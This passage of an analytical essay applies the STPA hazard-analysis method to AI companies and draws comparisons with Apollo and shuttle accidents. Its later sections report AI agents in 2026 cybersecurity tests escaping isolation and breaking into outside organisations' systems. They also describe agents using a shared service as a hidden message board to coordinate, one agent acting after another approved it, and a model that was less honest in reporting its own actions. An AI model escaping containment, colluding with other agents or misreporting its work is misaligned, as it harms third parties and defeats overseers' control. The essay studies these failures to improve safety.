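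Both studies set in AI companies define losses from the company's point of view, such as stolen intellectual property, damage to its reputation or a fine. Carlucci and colleagues add the loss of human control over the company's own code and infrastructure. They deliberately exclude harm to society because they think that combining it with harm to the company would make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. As a result, the analysis treats a leak that endangers many people outside the company as a loss of property.

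Carlucci and colleagues also did not rank their findings, because they judged that estimating likelihood or severity without operating data would give a false impression of precision. They modelled only a simplified control structure and have not confirmed that any of their scenarios occurs in practice.

They considered seven commands, including stopping an instance of the agent, changing its permissions and running a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). Their table lists no case in which any of these commands stops too soon or lasts too long, the type that describes Apollo 13's heaters. The omission makes sense for stopping an agent, which happens once, but it is harder to justify for shell commands, since some of them start programs that run for hours.

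### A stop command that comes too late

In one entry from Carlucci and colleagues, the control action is the company's safety and security staff stopping a running instance of the agent. It becomes unsafe when they stop the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. The study links this unsafe control action to the hazard that safeguards do not match what the model can do or how independently it works.

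Two of the loss scenarios explain how the delay could arise:

- Staff see that they need to stop the agent, but the company's procedure for deciding takes so long that the command no longer helps.
- A sign of trouble exists, but it waits in a queue or gets lost before it reaches them.

The safety requirement for this hazard is that the company must detect when a model's capabilities exceed what its safeguards can cover. It must then either strengthen the safeguards or limit the model to what they can cover.

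The chain is easy to follow, but its last step is weak because both scenarios are about delay, and better-matched safeguards would not necessarily make anyone act faster. The study has a more suitable requirement under a different hazard, that agents work faster than people can oversee them. Under this requirement, detecting and stopping a problem must take less time than the AI needs for any action that affects safety. If it takes longer, the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output. But the study's table does not link the late stop to that hazard.

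The mismatch arose because Carlucci and colleagues wrote their requirements by inverting each hazard, before they had looked for scenarios. They say a full application would produce more requirements. For this command, a company could name a person who may stop an agent without further approval and set a maximum time between a warning and the stop. In the public documents they used, the only stated delay between the end of an agent's task and a human review is about 30 minutes. In another of their scenarios, even a fast stop might not be enough because automated systems may already have picked up the harmful output. Holding output until someone has checked it would deal with that case too.

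### Do AI companies describe how they identify hazards?

Frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they look for in a model and what they will do if they find them. In 2025 Mylius reported that the frameworks mentioned workshops, discussions with experts and forecasting, but described no systematic method for identifying hazards. Similarly, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues that developers of products that use machine learning rarely use FMEA or STPA.

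The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a more favourable account. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) states that most frameworks describe structured exercises, such as threat modelling, for finding extreme risks in advance. The two accounts differ mainly over what counts as a systematic method. As the Forum describes it, threat modelling examines how particular kinds of attacker might use an AI model to do harm. This is a structured approach, but because it starts from an attacker, it would not normally lead anyone to ask who inside the company is allowed to stop an agent, or how long that takes.

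*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, was harsher. It scored 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The best company earned about a third of the possible score. The criteria cover much more than identifying hazards, so a company with a low score may still have a method for that step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise found that safety practices for frontier AI often do not match established risk management.

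Regulation has since pushed companies towards more formal language. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to identifying systemic (large-scale) risks through a specified structured process, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), the company's public summary under that code, states that OpenAI uses "a variety of structured processes" to identify such risks and to develop scenarios and threat models. The relevant section describes a holistic assessment that draws on internal research, outside experts and government agencies, but it names no hazard analysis method.

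Anthropic's public summary of its safety practices, updated in July 2026, lists thresholds for dangerous capabilities, regular evaluations, threat modelling with outside experts, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The list does not include STPA, FMEA or fault trees.

The main point of Mylius's finding therefore still holds for these two companies, since neither document explains a step-by-step method that an outsider could check for gaps, although OpenAI now describes its processes as structured. Two companies are too few to represent the whole industry, and both may do more internally than they publish. Anthropic also issues separate risk reports every three to six months that discuss its threat models and safeguards.

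In a separate analysis alongside their STPA, Carlucci and colleagues combined published frameworks, other company documents and legal requirements into a description of a generic company, and checked whether each command had a named controller and feedback. They found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The documents gave a named executive the authority to deploy a model temporarily before a full audit, but named nobody with the authority to pause or restrict one. They also did not identify who assesses catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models. The companies may well have assigned these duties internally, but the public cannot tell whether they have.

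### Has anyone checked the predictions?

None of these studies compared its predictions with later incidents. Mylius analysed hypothetical situations, as did Barrett and colleagues, while Qi and colleagues compared one analysis with another. Carlucci and colleagues say that testing their findings would need operating data that only the developers have.

The closest thing to a check on STPA comes from conventional software, not AI. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of the company's services. The people who ran the pilot judged that finding the defects at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is encouraging for the effort involved, but they were judging their own pilot in hindsight.

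Mylius proposes that AI companies run a similar pilot. One or two people would apply STPA to a single threat, and the company would compare their list with the hazards its existing methods had found. The comparison would show whether STPA finds more, but not whether the extra scenarios happen. To learn that, a company would have to date its list, keep it unchanged and compare it with every incident over the following year or two, including those the team had not listed.

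## Which of the blind spots does STPA carry over to AI?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of AI agents that left test environments and reached other organisations' computers. The STPA studies of AI lacked a comparison with real incidents, and these accounts allow a rough one. The incidents show which of the six classes of failure occur in AI development, but not how well STPA would have done, because neither account mentions using it on these tests.

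| Class | How far STPA narrows the gap | What it adds | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary gap | Partly | Prompts about people, software and feedback | Analysts choose where the diagram ends |
| Unexamined change | Slightly | A trail from each requirement back to a hazard | Nothing reopens the analysis when a model changes |
| False redundancy | Partly | Unsafe commands stay listed even if a backup exists | The diagram doesn't show that two safeguards share a weakness |
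| Understated consequence | Largely | No discount for low probability | Analysts choose which losses count |
| Acceptance by precedent | Slightly | Written predictions to compare with anomalies | Somebody has to make the comparison |
| Unheeded finding | Hardly | Managers' decisions appear on the diagram | Nobody has to act on the result |

### Tests outside the diagram

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests inside OpenAI, AI agents got round the controls that separated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

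The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The tests ran in an outside partner's environment and asked the models to break into fictional targets. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner had left a connection open.

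The companies had partly treated these tests as hazardous. Unlike the planners of the Apollo 1 test, they had taken a precaution against the hazard that did the harm, by trying to isolate the tests. But they gave the tests less protection than some of their other work. OpenAI had monitors reading models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

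Both companies had also deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them, so containment mattered more than usual. Anthropic wrote that a test with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". The Apollo 1 countdown similarly looked safe because the rocket's tanks were empty.

An analyst who drew the boundary around the developer, as Carlucci and colleagues did, would have left out the partner's test environment and the three organisations. If the boundary includes them, STPA leads fairly directly to the problem. The command "start a test run" is unsafe if staff give it while the environment has a working internet connection. One loss scenario is that each company assumes the other has checked for a connection. The resulting requirement is to check before every run, which Anthropic now asks of its partners. Anthropic also wants prompts to tell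 a model not to use the internet, instead of stating that it has no access, because that statement can be false.

This chain is easy to write in hindsight, but it uses ordinary STPA reasoning and requires no knowledge of how the model works. The analyst only has to decide that a test belongs in the analysis.

### Changes that nobody orders

When engineers know about a change, they can use STPA to look up what it affects, because each requirement traces back to a hazard. STPA has no step for detecting changes, so it depends on someone noticing that the analysis is out of date.

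Tracking changes is harder with a trained model than with a spacecraft. When North American altered Apollo 1's command module, an engineer at least wrote an order. OpenAI's later review found that attempts to probe the limits of the training environment and severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents both became more common during a run that contributed to the main model in the July incident. Nobody had ordered either change, and the control structure would have looked the same before and after.

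Rules can also drift through many small changes that are each reasonable. Carlucci and colleagues found that the companies' public documents describe access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated checks and isolated test environments, but not who writes the rules that these enforce. Code reviewers look at changes one at a time, so the documents don't show that anyone checks their combined effect.

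Anthropic's experience shows how much time and work a rule that reopens the analysis after every change might take. By the spring of 2026 the company was producing training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns, faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, and required staff to re-certify each repaired one before using it again. This was the company's own quality control, not STPA, but it required a new check after a change, which STPA does not.

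### Safeguards that share a weakness

On Apollo 13, two oxygen tanks that counted as independent shared a shelf. OpenAI's agents were mostly meant to work in isolation, but they shared a service for installing software, which they used as a message board to exchange discoveries and divide up work. A control structure drawn from the intended design would have had no arrow between agents. Barrett and colleagues excluded systems with several AI agents from their analysis, so their prompts do not fully cover this case either.

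Companies also use AI models to monitor other AI models. If both learned from similar data by similar methods, they may make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent attempts something dangerous in one run in 1,000 and a monitor misses one dangerous action in 100. If the two errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through in one run in 100,000. If the monitor misjudges the situation in the same way as the agent and misses half of these actions, one gets through in every 2,000 runs, which is 50 times as often.

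STPA guards against part of this error, because analysts keep an unsafe command on the list even when a monitor is supposed to catch it. But the diagram shows the agent and the monitor as separate boxes even if they share training. Analysts have to think of shared training themselves when they look for causes in the fourth step, just as analysts of Apollo 13 would have had to think of the shelf.

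The evidence from the July incident is mixed. One agent hesitated because an action looked unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent approved it on the message board. The second opinion from a similar model removed a safeguard. Other agents declined to take part, so agents of this kind did not all fail together. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, but it had improved the monitoring used in its review with knowledge of what had happened.

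### The worst case, and who defines it

STPA helps most with understated consequences, because analysts do not remove a hazard from the list for being unlikely. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment, but the agents escaped by combining several previously unknown flaws. Beforehand, analysts might well have estimated a tiny probability of escape. Under STPA, they would still have kept "an agent under test reaches outside systems" on the list.

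The protection depends on how analysts define a loss. Carlucci and colleagues defined losses from the developer's point of view, which makes it easy to overlook harm to a company like Hugging Face. Anthropic's account suggests that people had judged test environments by the sensitive information they held. Anthropic now says that a capable agent can be a substantial threat even in an environment that holds nothing sensitive.

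People can also misjudge an anomaly after the analysis is finished. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents crashed the shared software service at OpenAI. The security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed login details and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI writes that it had not yet understood what the agents' behaviour meant for containment. The shuttle programme responded to foam in much the same way, repairing the tiles and closing the problem, although OpenAI had far less time to learn from the pattern.

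### What a near miss changes

If a company carries out an STPA once and then files it, the analysis does not help it learn from later anomalies. Staff have to compare the STPA's scenarios with what agents do, and correct the diagram when something is missing.

Such a comparison requires people to notice the anomaly. Anthropic found six runs with unauthorised access among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic found it only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. Until then, the record would have looked almost as reassuring as a long run of safe shuttle flights. Two of the three affected organisations had not detected anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

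OpenAI's case is only a loose example of acceptance by precedent. Its leaders resumed testing after an anomaly, but its account indicates that they failed to understand the earlier signs rather than took them as proof of safety. Some of Anthropic's reviewers came closer to the shuttle pattern when they dismissed valid warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use longer.

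OpenAI's changes after July were inadequate. Its agents left a test environment again in September, and the company paused training for a second time (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). The pause was still a stronger response than NASA's to the foam loss on STS-112, when managers set a study deadline that fell after the next launch.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier AI to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. But reporting an incident to a regulator doesn't by itself make a company revisit its hazard analysis. Carlucci and colleagues also found that the public documents they studied mention incident reporting without naming anyone responsible for it.

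### Findings without authority

In an STPA diagram of an AI company, the command "approve the release" is unsafe if managers give it when tests show that the model does things outside its authorised tasks. The analysis can also require that test results reach those managers, but it cannot make them act on the results.

In late May, more than five weeks before the shared service crashed, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or its significance. Similarly, top managers at Challenger did not know about the engineers' objections to launching, but OpenAI's account does not describe anyone recommending that the company stop the tests.

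OpenAI has since tightened its rules on who must respond to a concern, who can stop a run and who may approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof where the Rogers Commission thought it belonged, on showing that continuing is safe rather than that it is dangerous. The rule also gives responders a stated authority to stop, which Carlucci and colleagues could not find in the public documents.

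*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues from past disasters that critics need independence, information, protection from retaliation and real influence on decisions, as well as permission to dissent. It cites experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not authentic. Its more practical model comes from engineers who keep large internet services running. Managers of these services agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and they delay new features once a service exceeds the limit. They can override the rule, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review.

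OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex the following month. The company said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on a test of staying within its authorised scope and another of reporting its own actions.

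This is good evidence that a warning can change a costly decision at an AI company. But the finding came from tests of the model's behaviour, so it does not show that managers would give the same weight to an STPA scenario that had not yet happened. Comparing the model with the previous one can reveal a step backwards, but not a weakness that both share.

The decision also rested with OpenAI alone. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits the company but argues that a private firm should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. The Columbia board similarly recommended an independent engineering authority. However, an outside body would depend on OpenAI for most of its evidence, and NASA's head of safety questioned the case for flying after STS-112, but the next flight went ahead.

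### Passing an analysis and being safe

The AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model performs. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues argue that no such score, however high, shows that a system is safe, because harm can arise from the way people, organisations and machines interact. They therefore recommend research on applying STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, to AI.

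Kroll and colleagues also warn against trusting the result too much. An analysis is valid only within the frame it sets, and they think people are more likely to treat passing an analysis as proof of safety when it is more detailed. Apollo 13 supports the general warning, because its safety assessment recorded no open item that should stop the mission. The claim about detail is more speculative, because they offer no measurements and a detailed diagram also gives reviewers more to check and dispute.

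STPA produces scenarios and requirements but has no pass mark, so "passing" can only mean that somebody has marked every requirement as met. In the July incidents, somebody could have marked a requirement such as "the test environment has no internet access" as met while the connection was open. A requirement is safer if it names a check that staff must repeat and a person who must stop the run if the check fails.

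### Hazard analyses drafted by language models

A language model can fill in hundreds of STPA entries quickly, which makes it easier to produce an analysis that looks complete. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Google's Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM without help. Both failed to apply systems thinking or to follow up on their earlier answers, which is a serious fault in a method whose steps depend on one another. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this result is weak evidence about the best current ones.

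Newer models still make errors that could lead people to understate a hazard. *SAFARI* (2026) tested them on car-safety analyses. The models often identified the main malfunction but left out conditions such as a bend, a slippery road or poor visibility. They also frequently misjudged whether a driver could avoid the harm. That judgement helps determine the safety rating, so one mistake can change how much protection engineers think a part needs.

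*Who Analyses the Analyser?* examines the tool as well as the model and lists typical errors, such as citing nonexistent safety standards, writing requirements too vague to test and not recording which prompt produced which entry. To prevent omissions, the researchers built software that creates an entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. They also gave the model 21 written rules, including one against inventing sources.

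To test the rules, they wrote 20 requests, each meant to provoke a particular error, such as a made-up citation. They ran every request three times under each of five sets of instructions and scored the 300 responses from 0 to 2:

| Instructions | Average score |
|---|---|
| No rules | 1.03 |
| A general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest | 1.05 |
| The 21 specific rules | 1.85 |

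With the specific rules, the share of fully safe responses rose from 10 to 80 per cent on these requests, which the researchers had not used when writing the rules. But the researchers wrote both the requests and the rules, and the score measures whether a response followed good practice, not whether it identified a system's real hazards.

Their other results show how much an analysis depends on which AI model does it. Five models from different companies analysed a car's emergency brakes, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing controller, and their averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. Either the shortest lists were incomplete or the longest were padded, and we can't tell which from the counts.

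The researchers also had pairs of models analyse the tool itself, looking for eight safety principles, such as keeping a log of every call to the model. The stronger pair found all eight. The weaker pair found only three between them, so both models missed the other five, and using a second model did not help with those. A program identified the principles by matching keywords, which is a crude measure of whether a model had understood the hazard.

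In an exploratory run, all eight principles appeared only when the models had the full set of rules. That result did not hold when the researchers repeated the experiment with fixed settings. The weaker pair of models then found six principles with no rules and three with all of them. The researchers reported this openly, and it is a reason for companies not to rely on a single run of such an analysis.

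The software also cannot close the boundary gap. It ensures that every listed command has entries, but the model drafts the diagram from an engineer's description. If both the description and the diagram leave out an outside testing partner, the finished analysis will have no empty entry to reveal the omission.

### Where the comparison with spaceflight breaks down

NASA's engineers could rely on physics that others had tested, and even Apollo 13's unsuitable heater switches had a rated voltage. A trained model has no such rating for its behavior. Its developers shape it through examples and rewards, then test it to find out how it behaves. Barrett and colleagues point out that older hazard analysis worked best on systems that behave predictably and do not learn or gain new abilities.

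This makes STPA's fourth step weaker for AI. An analyst can write that an agent might exceed its task, but has no handbook that explains when it will. The Challenger investigators could measure how slowly cold rubber springs back, but a month after disclosing its three incidents, Anthropic still could not say to what extent the models had realized they were on the real internet, or whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs.

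An agent can also search for a way round a control, which a seal or a switch cannot do. At OpenAI, 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board had never been solved by any model, and agents stuck on them tried increasingly risky methods. STPA prompts analysts to consider how controls fail, but with agents they must also consider a controlled system that keeps looking for gaps. Security engineers already think this way about human attackers.

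This is a difference of degree, because NASA's engineers did not properly understand foam loss either. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is too new for established safety methods. They are right about organisational failures such as unclear authority and lost warnings, which look much the same in a space agency and an AI company. Their argument is weaker for the trained model itself, and they leave open whether STAMP's tools need changes for systems that are specified by examples.

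AI developers have one advantage over NASA. They can run the same model thousands of times under different conditions, while NASA could not repeat the Challenger launch at different temperatures. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure while working on such tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

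Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating or could have done so. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems, while the same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This experiment is the closest equivalent to the Columbia test that fired foam at a wing panel, because it tests a suspected cause directly. But another AI model simulated the surroundings, and the next AI model may respond differently, whereas the properties of the material in a foam test stay the same.
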